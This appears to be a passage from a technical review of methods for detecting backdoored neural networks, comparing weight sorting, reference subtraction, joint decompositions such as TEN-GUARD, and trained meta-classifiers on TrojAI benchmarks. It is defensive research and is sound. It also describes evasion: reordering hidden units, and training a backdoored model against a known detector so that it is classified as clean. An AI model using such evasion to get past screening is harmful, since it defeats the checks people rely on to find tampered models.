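| GTSRB (traffic signs), vision transformer | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI street scenes, MobileNet | Pre-trained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| TrojAI street scenes, ResNet | Pre-trained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
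| TrojAI street scenes, vision transformer | Pre-trained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting probably helped the first group but hurt the second because of how the networks in each group were initialized. When training starts from random weights, any hidden unit can end up in any position. Across many such networks, every position therefore has the same distribution of weights, and none is more informative than another. Sorting makes the positions comparable. In models fine-tuned from the same original, a given position already has much the same role in each model, and a backdoor may change particular positions in a consistent way. Sorting mixes the weights at those positions with thousands of unrelated ones.

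The two groups also differ in data and attacks, so the table does not isolate the effect of the starting weights. The Fashion-MNIST test with a change of trigger, described earlier, is better controlled because all the networks started from random weights. In that test, Huster and colleagues' detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.45 to 0.63 without sorting and 0.83 to 1.00 with it.

Some randomly initialised networks do not need sorting. The CIFAR-100 classifiers in the table reached 1.00 without it. TrojAI's reinforcement-learning models also started from random weights, and their unsorted weights scored 1.00 in one round and 0.89 in another, compared with 1.00 and 0.87 after sorting. Sorting may be unnecessary here because a backdoor shifts the average of a whole tensor, which does not depend on the order of the weights, or because it changes weights attached to the output classes, whose order is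 fixed.

The amount by which sorting hurt results on fine-tuned models also varied. On TrojAI's leaderboard, sorting left the score unchanged at 0.96 for one set of object detectors and lowered it from 0.97 to 0.81 for question-answering models. In the round with the street-scene classifiers, the leaderboard score was 0.99 with and without sorting, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.80 to 0.94 in the table. Huster and colleagues don't explain the difference, though they describe the general loss as slight.

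They also tried using singular vectors, sorting along separate dimensions, and aligning the models, which means reordering one network's units to match another's as closely as possible. Alignment should preserve the connections that sorting loses, but none of these methods reliably did better than simple sorting.

### Normalising and subtracting a reference model

Normalising removes differences in overall scale. Huster and colleagues divide the weights by their standard deviation, either separately for each tensor or once for the whole model. Normalising each tensor separately also removes differences in weight scale between layers, which normalising the whole model preserves. Neither method can undo the rescaling of a single unit, because that changes only some entries of a tensor. In their tests on sorted weights without a reference model, normalising each tensor raised the ROC-AUC in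 four of six TrojAI rounds (for example, from 0.83 to 0.91 on question answering) and lowered it by 0.01 and 0.02 in the other two.

If the models were fine-tuned from one known original, the screener can subtract its weights:

Δ*T* = *T* − *T*ref

Here *T* is a tensor from the suspect and *T*ref is the same tensor from the original. Subtraction alone does not help a linear classifier separate the models, because it shifts them all by the same amount, but it becomes useful when combined with normalising. Suppose the original's weights have a standard deviation of 0.05 and fine-tuning changes them by about 0.001. The changes then account for only about 1/2,500 of the variance, so dividing the full weights by their standard deviation barely adjusts for the size of the changes. If the screener subtracts first, normalising puts the changes themselves on a common scale. This makes a model that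 moved far from the original comparable with one that moved only a little, but it discards the distance each one moved.

Reference subtraction raised Huster and colleagues' unsorted, normalised scores from 0.90 to 0.96 on object detection, from 0.97 to 0.99 on image classification and from 0.90 to 0.97 on question answering. On a second object-detection round, where the training and test models differed in their data and triggers, the method performed close to chance with or without the subtraction.

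An attacker can easily disrupt this preparation by reordering the hidden units of a fine-tuned model, which makes almost every weight differ greatly from the original. The screener can often undo this, because each unit in the first hidden layer will have incoming weights that point in almost the same direction as those of one unit in the original. Matching these units restores the layer's order, and the screener can then do the same for the next layer. Comparing directions also reveals any positive rescaling of the units.

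### Networks that ignore the order of units

Sorting and statistics fix in advance what information the detector receives. A permutation-invariant network instead takes raw weights and learns its own features, but its design guarantees the same output for every ordering.

Reese and colleagues explain SRI's approach through a function of three numbers. A general formula up to second order has 13 coefficients. If the order of the numbers must not matter, it reduces to

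*a* + *b*Σ*x*ᵢ + *c*Σ*x*ᵢ² + *d*(Σ*x*ᵢ)²,

which has four coefficients however many numbers there are. SRI extended this to matrices whose rows and columns can be reordered separately. Its networks alternate ordinary layers with sums of products of the weights. Such sums can express the total of the fourth powers of the singular values, for example, so the network could in principle learn to use the spectrum without anyone calculating it first.

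The drawback is high memory use. SRI found that the intermediate features for ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights did not fit on a graphics card with 24 GB. The weights take up only 40 MB, but the settings in the report's sample code produce about 750 intermediate numbers for each weight, or 30 GB in total.

SRI therefore tested raw weights only on a round of small malware detectors, where they gave a ROC-AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for SRI's histogram-based network. ICSI's statistics reached 0.99 on the same round, so the more flexible representation did not produce the better detector. SRI had made its networks ignore the order of the layers so that they could handle unfamiliar architectures, and it suggested that this may have discarded too much information.

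Later designs handle more kinds of model. *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2023) covers simple feedforward and convolutional networks. *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) extends the idea to any collection of weight tensors, if someone first describes its symmetries. The software in *Interfaces and Modules* (Kozyra and Bronstein, 2026) works out these symmetries from a model's code.

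Their encoder also needs much less memory because it groups units that share an ordering and passes long-range information between groups instead of between units. A transformer with 85 million weights has 301 of these groups but about 84,000 units. One training step on a fully connected network with 30 million weights took about 10 to 11 GiB, so SRI's example with 10 million weights would probably fit on a 24 GB card. However, the software rejects models with rotary position embeddings, which most current open language models use, and it does not handle the mixing of query and key coordinates described above. Kozyra and Bronstein tested the encoder on predicting how well networks perform, and its value for finding backdoors is unknown.

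### Choosing a representation

The choice of form depends first on whether the models share a starting point. If they have the same architecture, the screener can check this by correlating the weights in matching positions of a large hidden tensor. In the example where fine-tuning changes the weights by about 0.001, the correlation with the original would be about 0.9998. For networks trained from separate random starts, it should be close to 0.

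- If the correlation is close to 1 and the original is available, subtract it, normalise the differences and keep their order.
- If the correlation is close to 0, first check whether someone has reordered a fine-tuned model. Otherwise, normalise and sort each tensor.
- If the architectures differ, use outputs on common probes when the models do the same task, and histograms or statistics for each layer when they do not. Detectors trained on such features may still fail on an unfamiliar architecture.

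Random projection can then shorten the result if it is too long to process. A permutation-invariant network is worth trying only when the models are small enough and there are plenty of labelled examples. Given the exceptions among the CIFAR-100 and reinforcement-learning models, anyone who has labelled models should also compare sorted and unsorted weights on models held out of the detector's training, and keep whichever works better.

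## Decomposing the whole group at once

Hossain and Oates first applied joint decomposition to backdoors in 2022, using the weights of digit classifiers and object detectors. They switched to activations for TEN-GUARD in January 2024, then returned to weights that March and combined three decompositions. Only in TEN-GUARD did they judge a model by its correlation with other models. In the two papers that used weights, they used the decomposition to extract features for a classifier trained on labelled models.

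### Three decompositions

All three decompositions start with one table of numbers, *X*ₖ, for each model *k*. In the weight papers, each row comes from one layer, shortened to 2,000 columns by random projection. In TEN-GUARD, the rows come from example images. Each decomposition treats every row as a mixture of a few hidden rows, called sources, and matches each model's sources with those of the other models.

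Independent vector analysis (IVA) developed from independent component analysis, which handles a single table. Suppose a table has two rows that mix the sources *s*₁ and *s*₂, with *x*₁ = 2*s*₁ + *s*₂ and *x*₂ = *s*₁ − *s*₂. If we know these coefficients, we can recover the sources as *s*₁ = (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/3 and *s*₂ = (*x*₁ − 2*x*₂)/3. When the coefficients are unknown, independent component analysis searches for the combinations of rows that are most statistically independent of each other.

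Having several related tables makes this easier. Arvila, Nordhausen and colleagues (2025), in *Independent vector analysis*, give the example of electrical recordings from the scalps of several people doing the same task. Similar brain regions should be active in each person, but the electrodes mix their signals differently because people's heads differ. IVA describes this as

*X*ₖ = *A*ₖ*S*ₖ, for *k* = 1, …, *K*,

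where both the mixing matrix *A*ₖ and the sources *S*ₖ can differ between tables. It then chooses unmixing matrices *D*ₖ, which recover the sources as *S*ₖ = *D*ₖ*X*ₖ, to minimise

Σⱼ[Σₖ*H*(*s*ⱼₖ) − *I*(*s*ⱼ)] − Σₖ ln|det *D*ₖ|.

*H*(*s*ⱼₖ) is the entropy of source *j* in model *k*, and *I*(*s*ⱼ) is the information that the *K* versions of source *j* share. The more they share, the lower the cost function, so IVA favours sources that have counterparts in other models. The last term stops IVA from reducing the entropy just by shrinking the sources. If the models have nothing in common, *I* is zero and the problem splits into *K* separate independent component analyses.

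IVA assumes that the sources within a model are independent of each other and that each one depends on its counterparts in the other models. An earlier paper with the same title, *Independent Vector Analysis* (2013), adds that a source may depend on at most one source in any other dataset. IVA also cannot separate two normally distributed sources that have the same pattern of correlations across the models.

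Even when these conditions hold, the sign of each source is arbitrary and can differ between models. A correlation of −0.4 between two models is therefore as much evidence of a link as one of +0.4.

Multiset canonical correlation analysis (MCCA) is simpler. It takes a weighted sum of the rows in each table, *y*ₖ = *w*ₖᵀ*X*ₖ, and chooses the weights to make these *K* sums correlate as strongly as possible, for example by maximising the total correlation over all pairs. It then looks for a second set of sums that are uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Arvila and colleagues describe IVA as an extension of MCCA that doesn't require each new set to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones and also uses forms of dependence that correlation misses. For example, if each value in one model's source has the same size as the matching value in another's but a random sign, the two sources have zero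 correlation, so MCCA cannot use the link between them, but IVA can.

PARAFAC2 uses a different equation:

*X*ₖ ≈ *A* diag(*c*ₖ)*B*ₖᵀ.

All models share the mixing matrix *A*. The list *c*ₖ gives the strength of each component in model *k*, and the columns of *B*ₖ are that model's own patterns. The product *B*ₖᵀ*B*ₖ must be the same for every model, so the patterns can point in different directions in different models but must keep the same lengths and the same angles between them. PARAFAC2 minimises the squared error of the fit and doesn't assume the components are independent.

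Acar, Roald, Hossain and colleagues (2022), in *Tracing Evolving Networks Using Tensor Factorizations vs. ICA-Based Approaches*, compared PARAFAC2 with IVA on simulated brain data. The two methods were equally accurate when the data met the assumptions of both. IVA did better when the mixing differed between tables, which PARAFAC2 does not allow, but IVA's accuracy depended on the number of samples and the distribution of the data.

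PARAFAC2 also needs enough tables to give a unique answer. Acar and colleagues cite a sufficient condition for *R* components:

*K* ≥ *R*(*R* + 1)(*R* + 2)(*R* + 3)/24.

This requires 35 models for four components and 70 for five, although in practice far fewer have been enough.

In PARAFAC2, reordering the columns of one model's table reorders the patterns in *B*ₖ but leaves *A* and *c*ₖ unchanged. If the columns are hidden units, a screener can therefore compare the strengths in *c*ₖ between models without first matching the models' units. Correlating one model's patterns with another's still requires matching the columns.

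### TEN-GUARD step by step

Hossain and Oates apply TEN-GUARD separately to each set of networks with the same architecture. The procedure is:

1. Run example images through every network and record the final layer's activations.
2. Use random projection to turn each network's activations into a table of the same size.
3. For IVA, reduce each table to 10 rows with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps 90% of the variance. PARAFAC2 uses the full table.
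4. Decompose all *K* tables together.
5. Take one matching source from each model. For IVA, this is the source with the highest correlation across models.
6. Correlate these sources in pairs, which gives a *K*-by-*K* matrix.
7. Keep the correlations with a *p*-value below 0.05, after a Bonferroni correction for the number of pairs.
8. Flag a model if it has at least one significant correlation of the required kind.

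Reproducing this would require guessing some details. The paper doesn't give the number of images or the number of columns after projection. It describes the activations as an *M* × *C* × *L* array, where *C* is the number of classes and *L* the number of layers. With only the final layer, *L* is 1, so each of the *MC* rows would hold a single number, leaving nothing to project. *C* may instead be the number of classes the example images come from, with *M* images per class, so that the projection acts on each image's list of activations.

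The paper also doesn't say whether all the example images were clean. Including triggered ones would make the test unrealistically easy.

### The 38 ResNet50 models

Hossain and Oates show the full correlation matrix for the 38 ResNet50 networks in the test set of TrojAI's June 2020 round. With IVA, the results were:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 19 | 3 | 22 |
| Clean | 3 | 13 | 16 |
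| Total | 22 | 16 | 38 |

The method classified 32 of the 38 models correctly, an accuracy of 84%. It flagged 22 models, 19 of which were backdoored, and missed three other backdoored models, so its precision and recall were both 86%.

These rates are quite uncertain. The exact 95% confidence intervals are 65% to 97% for the detection rate and 4% to 46% for the false positive rate.

PARAFAC2 had the same recall on these models, with a precision of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.87. Those figures correspond to flagging 19 backdoored models and two clean ones, just one fewer clean model than IVA flagged.

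The accuracy and ROC-AUC on all the test sets were:

| Test set | IVA accuracy | PARAFAC2 accuracy | PARAFAC2 ROC-AUC | K-Arm ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| TrojAI test, ResNet50 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| TrojAI test, DenseNet121 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| TrojAI test, Inception-v3 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
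| TrojAI holdout, ResNet50 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| TrojAI holdout, DenseNet121 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| TrojAI holdout, Inception-v3 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

K-Arm, the strongest of the five rival methods in the comparison, is a trigger-inversion method from a team led by Purdue University. PARAFAC2 was at least as good as IVA throughout. Hossain and Oates attribute this to PARAFAC2 having unique solutions and not needing IVA's statistical assumptions.

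The source of the ROC-AUC figures is unclear. The flagging rule gives only a yes or no, and for such a rule the ROC-AUC is the average of the detection rate and the share of clean models it does not flag. That average would be 0.87 for PARAFAC2 on the 38 ResNet50 networks, but the paper reports 0.89. Hossain and Oates presumably ranked the models by a score they do not describe, such as the smallest *p*-value.

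### What the flagging rule needs to know

The labels a screener needs depend on which version of the rule Hossain and Oates intended. In their description of the method, they flag a test model if it correlates significantly with a backdoored model from the training set. This requires reference models labelled as backdoored, but no labels for the models under test. In the caption to the 38-model matrix, they instead flag any model with at least one significant correlation, which requires no labels. Their poster at the ICASSP conference in 2024 repeats this second version.

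The text accompanying the matrix gives yet another wording of the rule, in which the model must correlate with "any other backdoor model". All 38 networks came from the test set, so applying this rule would require the labels of the models under test. The wording seems to have made no difference here, because the text implies that the other 13 clean networks had no significant correlations, but it could make a large difference in a batch where clean models correlate with each other.

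The versions also fail in different ways. Without labels, a significant correlation flags both models in the pair, so the screener can catch a lone backdoored model only by also flagging a clean one. With labelled references, it can catch a lone backdoored model, but each added reference increases the chance of a false match. In the ResNet50 case, the screener compared each of the 16 clean models with 22 backdoored models, and 3 of the clean models matched at least one. If the comparisons were independent, this would be about one false match per 106 comparisons, and a clean model compared with 500 backdoored references would have a 99% chance of at least one false match. A stricter correction for the number of comparisons would reduce false matches but miss more backdoors.

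The rule depends on backdoored models' activations staying in the same subspace. Hossain and Oates cite Activation Clustering as support, but that method groups training examples inside one network, so it offers no evidence that separately trained networks share a subspace. It's also unclear why clean models would not correlate with backdoored ones. The MNIST networks all classify about 99% of ordinary digits correctly, so their outputs on the same clean images should be very similar, whether or not they have a backdoor.

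### The significance test

Hossain and Oates say they used a two-sample t-test to decide which correlations were significant. This test compares the averages of two lists and doesn't measure correlation. Two identical lists have a correlation of 1 but the same average, so the t-test result would not be significant. Adding 10 to every number in one list would leave the correlation at 1 but could make the result highly significant. IVA assumes that every source has an average of zero, so the t-test should find no differences in data that fit the model.

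They may have meant the ordinary test of a correlation coefficient *r*, which also uses a t distribution:

*t* = *r*√[(*n* − 2)/(1 − *r*²)],

where *n* is the number of paired values. If TEN-GUARD used 2,000 columns, as the weight papers did, this test would count any correlation above about 0.044 as significant at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction for the 703 pairs among 38 models would raise this only to about 0.09. Ordinary similarity between clean models could easily exceed that.

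The number of columns can also exaggerate the amount of data. Projecting a digit classifier's 10 outputs to 2,000 columns still leaves only 10 independent numbers, but the test would treat them as 2,000.

IVA and MCCA choose sources because they correlate, so testing those same sources for correlation makes the *p*-values too small. With two tables of pure noise, each with 10 rows and 2,000 columns, the best-matching pair of weighted sums would typically have a correlation of about 0.13, well above both thresholds. The effect remains with 38 models, but it is weaker because each model's weights have to suit the other 37 at once.

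A screener can measure this effect by shuffling the columns of each model's table separately, rerunning the decomposition and recording the largest correlation. Repeating this many times shows how large a correlation chance alone produces. For PARAFAC2, shuffling the patterns in *B*ₖ is enough, because reordering a table's columns only reorders those patterns. Shuffling also destroys any real similarity between the clean models, so the screener should also run the whole procedure on an all-clean batch. TEN-GUARD's published tests do not include such a batch.

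### Sorting the models into two clusters

Hossain and Oates also plotted each model by its contributions to the first two sources, then grouped the points with two-means clustering, which forms two clusters by keeping points as close as possible to their cluster's centre. With PARAFAC2, the backdoored ResNet50 networks mostly formed a tight cluster, and the clean networks formed a looser one.

Hossain and Oates describe the coordinates as two columns of the mixing matrix *A*, with one row per model. But in PARAFAC2 all models share *A*. Acar and colleagues explain that the matrix with one row per dataset is *C*, which contains the strengths *c*ₖ. If Hossain and Oates used those strengths, the clustering may be more reliable than the correlation test, because the strengths do not depend on the order of the columns.

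They judged the clusters by their silhouette score, which compares each point's average distance to its own cluster, *a*, with its average distance to the other cluster, *b*. The score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*, averaged over all points, and its best possible value is 1. PARAFAC2 scored between 0.75 and 0.84 on the eight test sets, and IVA scored between 0.71 and 0.81.

These scores do not measure how well the clusters match the true labels. Two-means clustering always returns two groups, even from an all-clean batch, and points spread evenly along a line would score about 0.63. The reported scores are higher, so the models probably did form clusters. But a screener would need some labelled models to learn which cluster is backdoored, and in another collection the split might reflect differences in training data rather than backdoors.

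### Classifying the decomposed weights

The papers on weights use the recovered sources as features for a classifier. In 2022, Hossain and Oates used IVA alone and compared three classifiers. A random forest did best, with the ROC-AUC of 0.91 on MNIST networks mentioned earlier and 0.89 on TrojAI's object detectors. On the same two sets, a nearest-neighbour classifier scored 0.86 and 0.83, and a single decision tree scored 0.84 and 0.78.

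In March 2024, Hossain and Oates combined the sources from IVA, MCCA and PARAFAC2 and trained a forest of 4,000 trees on them. The results were much better:

| Models | Training models | Test models | Sources per model | Accuracy | ROC-AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST classifiers | 400 | 50 | 12 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.22 |
| TrojAI image classifiers | 1,000 | 100 | 46 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
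| TrojAI object detectors | 144 | 144 | 25 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.33 |

When they used one decomposition at a time, PARAFAC2 gave the highest accuracy, followed by IVA and then MCCA.

These scores are only weakly connected to the theory. Each projected number is a sum of many weights multiplied by random numbers, so it is close to normally distributed whatever the weights are, and IVA can use little beyond ordinary correlation. If the screener projects the same layer of two models with the same random matrix, the expected correlation between the results is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights. For networks trained from separate random starts, that cosine is usually near zero. If each model has its own random matrix, even the correlation between identical layers disappears.

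PARAFAC2 has a different problem with the TrojAI classifiers, which came from three architectures. It shares the matrix *A* across all models, so a given row must have the same role in each one. But the 30 layers that Hossain and Oates took from a ResNet50 do not correspond one by one to those of a DenseNet121 or an Inception-v3.

The classifier must have found some useful difference, but it may not have been a shared source.

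The description of the features is also incomplete. A digit classifier has 12 sources, each a row of 2,000 numbers, for 24,000 numbers in total. Hossain and Oates call the sources 12 features but do not explain how each row enters the random forest. Their published algorithm uses IVA in the step labelled MCCA, probably by mistake.

IVA numbers its sources consistently within one run, but the numbering may change in the next. If a screener decomposes the training models and new models separately, source 3 in one set may not correspond to source 3 in the other. Decomposing them together avoids this, but it also changes the training features, so the screener has to retrain the classifier whenever new models arrive. The screener also has to make the sources' arbitrary signs consistent, because a random forest treats a row and its negative as different inputs.

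The detector performed worse on kinds of models it had not been trained on. When Hossain and Oates trained it on MNIST networks and tested it on TrojAI image classifiers, the ROC-AUC was only 0.66. Training on TrojAI and testing on MNIST gave 0.75, which they describe as excelling. Training on both collections gave 0.98 on MNIST and 0.94 on TrojAI. The high scores therefore depend on having labelled models similar to the ones being tested.

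### How far the experiments support the method

The MNIST tests are the weakest evidence that the method detects a general signature of backdoors, because all the backdoored networks had the same white patch as a trigger and the same target class. A method that had learned only the effects of this one backdoor could have scored just as well.

The tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, covered more classes but still used a white patch. Hossain and Oates trained 550 ResNet-18 networks. For half of them, they poisoned 10% of the training images in every class. The backdoored networks had an attack success rate of 98.89%. They averaged 90.78% accuracy on ordinary images, compared with 92.12% for the clean networks. This gap of 1.34 percentage points might be enough to identify many of the backdoored networks from their accuracy alone, but Hossain and Oates did not test this.

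The results on the TrojAI classifiers are better evidence, because the triggers varied and a separate team had trained the models. TEN-GUARD's accuracy of 0.81 to 0.87 on these models suggests that it detected something more general than one trigger.

The test sets are small, though. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 sets had 50 networks each, so misclassifying one network changes accuracy by two percentage points. The TrojAI test and holdout sets each had 100, divided among three architectures. PARAFAC2's ROC-AUC was never more than 0.02 above K-Arm's, a difference far too small to establish with so few models.

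Some of the published figures are also hard to reconcile with the sizes of the test sets. An accuracy measured once on 50 networks must be a multiple of 2%, but TEN-GUARD reports 92.07% on MNIST in one place, and the March paper reports 0.97. The figures could be averages over several runs, although neither paper mentions this.

The confidence intervals in the papers do not match the formula given there, 1.96√[accuracy × (1 − accuracy)/*n*]. The formula gives ±0.09 for PARAFAC2 on CIFAR-10, where Hossain and Oates print ±0.04, and ±0.03 for the object detectors in the March paper, where they print ±0.08. They also treat narrower intervals as a sign that their method is more robust, but under this formula, once accuracy is above 50%, higher accuracy on the same models is enough to narrow the interval.

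The results for the rival methods need similar caution. Neural Cleanse searches for a small trigger for each class and looks for a class whose trigger is unusually small. Its accuracy on MNIST is 0.84 in TEN-GUARD and 0.77 in the March paper. Both papers describe 450 networks, with the same average accuracies and attack success rates, and report the same running time for Neural Cleanse, so these appear to be the same models. The difference is three or four networks out of 50, and neither paper explains it.

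Hossain and Oates also acknowledge that, apart from K-Arm, the rival methods had not been developed on TrojAI's models. Activation Clustering was at a particular disadvantage because it was designed to find poisoned examples in a training set, which a screener does not have. Its ROC-AUC of 0.55 to 0.60 on TrojAI models is therefore weak evidence of how well it does its intended job.

Official TrojAI results provide a better comparison. Reese and colleagues list a ROC-AUC of 0.91 for Purdue's trigger inversion on the June 2020 round. On models from that round, Hossain and Oates reported 0.83 to 0.89 for TEN-GUARD and 0.81 to 0.88 for K-Arm, its strongest rival. The official figure covers all three architectures together, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that K-Arm can perform better than it did in their tests. The best entry on the round's holdout set in 2020 scored 0.971, compared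 with 0.85 to 0.87 for TEN-GUARD on the same set.

The March paper's weight-based detector did better, scoring 0.96 on the same round's test set. On object detectors, its ROC-AUC was 0.97, close to the 0.96 that Reese and colleagues report for Purdue on what appears to be the same round. But its cross-entropy was nearly twice as high, at 0.33 compared with 0.17. Reese and colleagues also note that this round favoured trained detectors because it had only two architectures and one dataset.

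A stronger test would use different triggers and target classes for the reference models and the models under test, and would include batches with no backdoors. It would fix the flagging rule and the threshold in advance. It would also need more models, because measuring an accuracy of about 90% to within three percentage points requires nearly 400 test networks.

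## Training a detector on models labelled clean or backdoored

The papers by Hossain and Oates on decomposing weights ended with a random forest trained on labelled models. Other researchers have trained such classifiers without any decomposition. The procedure has four steps:

1. Build or obtain models of known status that resemble the ones to be screened.
2. Turn each model into a list of features, taken from its weights or from its outputs on chosen inputs.
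3. Fit a classifier that estimates the probability of a backdoor from those features.
4. Extract the same features from each suspect and run the classifier on them.

The choice of labelled models matters at least as much as the choice of classifier, because the classifier may learn training artefacts instead of signs of a backdoor.

### Learning the probes together with the classifier

Two research groups published detectors in 2019 that need only a model's outputs. Ordinary images make poor probes for this purpose, because a backdoored model treats them much as a clean one does. Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, and Xu, Wang and colleagues, in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, therefore optimised the probe images along with the classifier. Kolouri and colleagues minimised

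Σₙ*L*(*h*(*f*ₙ(*z*₁), …, *f*ₙ(*z*ₖ)), *c*ₙ) + λΣⱼ*R*(*z*ⱼ).

Here *f*ₙ(*z*ⱼ) is the output of labelled model *n* on probe *j*, *c*ₙ is the model's label, *h* is the classifier and *L* is the cross-entropy. *R* adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the last term favours smooth probes. Xu and colleagues left that term out and used a small two-layer network for *h*, while Kolouri and colleagues used a linear classifier.

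The labelled models stay fixed during this optimisation. In Xu and colleagues' version, the probes start as random noise. At each step, the gradient of the loss is passed back through the classifier and each labelled model to the probes' pixels, which are then adjusted to make the two groups easier to separate. With ten probes and ten classes, each model's outputs form a list of 100 numbers. The screener needs the labelled models' weights to calculate the gradient, but can test a suspect model using only its outputs.

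For MNIST, Kolouri and colleagues trained 900 clean and 900 backdoored networks and used half of each to train the detector. For CIFAR-10, they trained 500 of each and used 800 of these 1,000 networks to train the detector. They drew 20 small patches as triggers and kept ten for the test networks, so none of the test triggers appeared in the detector's training data. The detector's ROC-AUC was close to 1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 0.96 on German traffic signs, and 0.94 on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes.

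They also tried using random noise images as probes and training only the classifier. This worked on MNIST at the default setting, with half as many poisoned images as clean ones. When the ratio of poisoned to clean images was 1%, accuracy fell to almost 60% with noise but stayed above 95% with the optimised probes. Heavy poisoning apparently changes a network's response even to meaningless input, so heavily poisoned networks are an easy test for a detector.

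Xu and colleagues called their detector Meta Neural Trojan Detection. To prepare it for attacks they could not foresee, they drew the backdoors in their training models at random. Their formula for a triggered image, applied to each pixel, was

*x*′ = (1 − *m*)*x* + *m*[(1 − α)*t* + α*x*].

The mask *m* is 1 where the trigger lies and 0 elsewhere, *t* is the pattern, and α is its transparency. With α = 0, the pattern replaces the pixels under it. With α = 0.9 and a mask that covers the whole picture, a white pattern changes a grey pixel from 0.5 to 0.55. They also drew the target class at random and poisoned between 5% and 50% of the data.

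For each task, the detector was trained on 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored models, with 256 more of each for validation. These models were trained on only 2% of the original training set, on the assumption that the screener had little data. On CIFAR-10, the clean ones reached 39% accuracy, compared with 61% for the clean models under test. The detector's ROC-AUC still averaged 0.97 over nine tests covering images, speech commands, electricity use and film reviews, with a low of 0.89 on the reviews.

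Xu and colleagues then tested the same kind of detector on attacks and data that differed from its training models:

| Difference from the training models | MNIST ROC-AUC | CIFAR-10 ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None: random small patches | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Five new trigger shapes | 0.97–1.00 | 0.89–0.98 |
| All-to-all backdoors | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Backdoors added to a finished model by retraining | 1.00 | 0.99 |
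| Backdoors that stay dormant until the user fine-tunes the model | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Training models built from a different image collection | 0.99 | 0.83 |

New attacks hardly mattered here, but different data noticeably lowered the CIFAR-10 score. New architectures also made detection harder. Using models that tell dogs from cats, Xu and colleagues trained the detector on five architectures and tested it on a sixth, repeating this for each of the six. The ROC-AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.90, with only 64 training models per architecture and 32 test models each time.

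A variant trained only on clean models did much worse. It scored almost 1.00 on one electricity test but no better than chance on film reviews and on MNIST with blended triggers. Clean examples were therefore not enough in general, and the detector learned much of what it needed from the randomly generated backdoors.

An attacker with a copy of the detector can add its output to the training loss and so train a backdoored model to be classified as clean. Xu and colleagues found that this always defeated the basic detector, with negligible loss of accuracy or attack success. As a countermeasure, they gave the classifier secret random weights and optimised only the probes. Attackers who trained against random classifiers of their own lowered the average ROC-AUC only to 0.89, though it fell to 0.76 in the worst of the nine tests. The screener can draw new random weights for each batch without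 retraining the labelled models.

### Weight statistics and linear classifiers in TrojAI

TrojAI's contractors had the suspects' weights, so they could extract features without running the models. ICSI fed its layer statistics to classifiers that combine many decision trees. Huster and colleagues used logistic regression on the weights themselves, after the normalising and reference subtraction described earlier. Logistic regression estimates the probability of a backdoor as

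*p* = 1/(1 + exp[−(*w*·*x* + *b*)]),

where *x* is the list of the model's selected weights. The coefficients *w* and the constant *b* minimise the average cross-entropy over the labelled models. A positive coefficient means that a larger value of that weight makes a backdoor more likely. A penalty on large coefficients limits overfitting, and Huster and colleagues chose its strength by holding out a random 10% of the training models 30 times and keeping the setting with the lowest cross-entropy on them.

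A network may have tens of millions of weights, but the TrojAI rounds in these tests supplied only 120 to 288 labelled models each. With so many more features than examples, a linear classifier can separate almost any labels perfectly, including random ones. To reduce the number of features, Huster and colleagues first trained a separate classifier on each tensor, ranked the tensors by average ROC-AUC on held-out models and kept the best 25. They then scored each weight in those tensors on its own and kept the 1,000 whose ROC-AUC was furthest from 0.5 in either direction.

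The first stage keeps large tensors from crowding out small ones. With 20 clean and 20 backdoored models, a tensor of 20 million independent weights unrelated to backdoors would contain, by chance, about 1,000 weights with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.86 or at most 0.14. These could easily displace a useful weight from a normalisation layer with only 64 entries. The first stage would rank the large tensor low, because a classifier trained on it would do no better than chance on held-out models. Without this stage, the detector's ROC-AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.91 on question answering and from 0.89 to 0.82 on one reinforcement-learning round. It changed by 0.02 or less on the other four rounds.

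The same arithmetic applies to anyone who repeats the procedure. If the screener selects weights using all the labelled models before setting some aside for testing, even a detector that cannot tell clean models from backdoored ones can score very well on the test models.

Reese and colleagues report the following results for the two detectors, with a dash where they give no figure:

| Round and task | Training models | ICSI ROC-AUC | ICSI cross-entropy | Linear ROC-AUC | Linear cross-entropy |
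|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 144 | – | – | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| 11, image classification | 288 | – | – | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 12, malware detection | – | 0.99 | 0.15 | – | – |
| 13, object detection | 121 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 1.14 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 238 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 15, question answering | 120 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 222 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
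| 17, malware detection | – | 0.99 | 0.11 | – | – |
| 18, malware detection | – | 0.72 | 0.97 | – | – |

Huster and colleagues tried seven versions of the linear detector on these rounds, and the table shows the one they found most reliable, so its scores may be slightly optimistic. But they used the same method on every round, while rival teams generally tailored theirs to each round.

Good labelled models are not sufficient by themselves. On round 11, SRI's histogram-based network scored only 0.68, far below the linear detector's 0.99.

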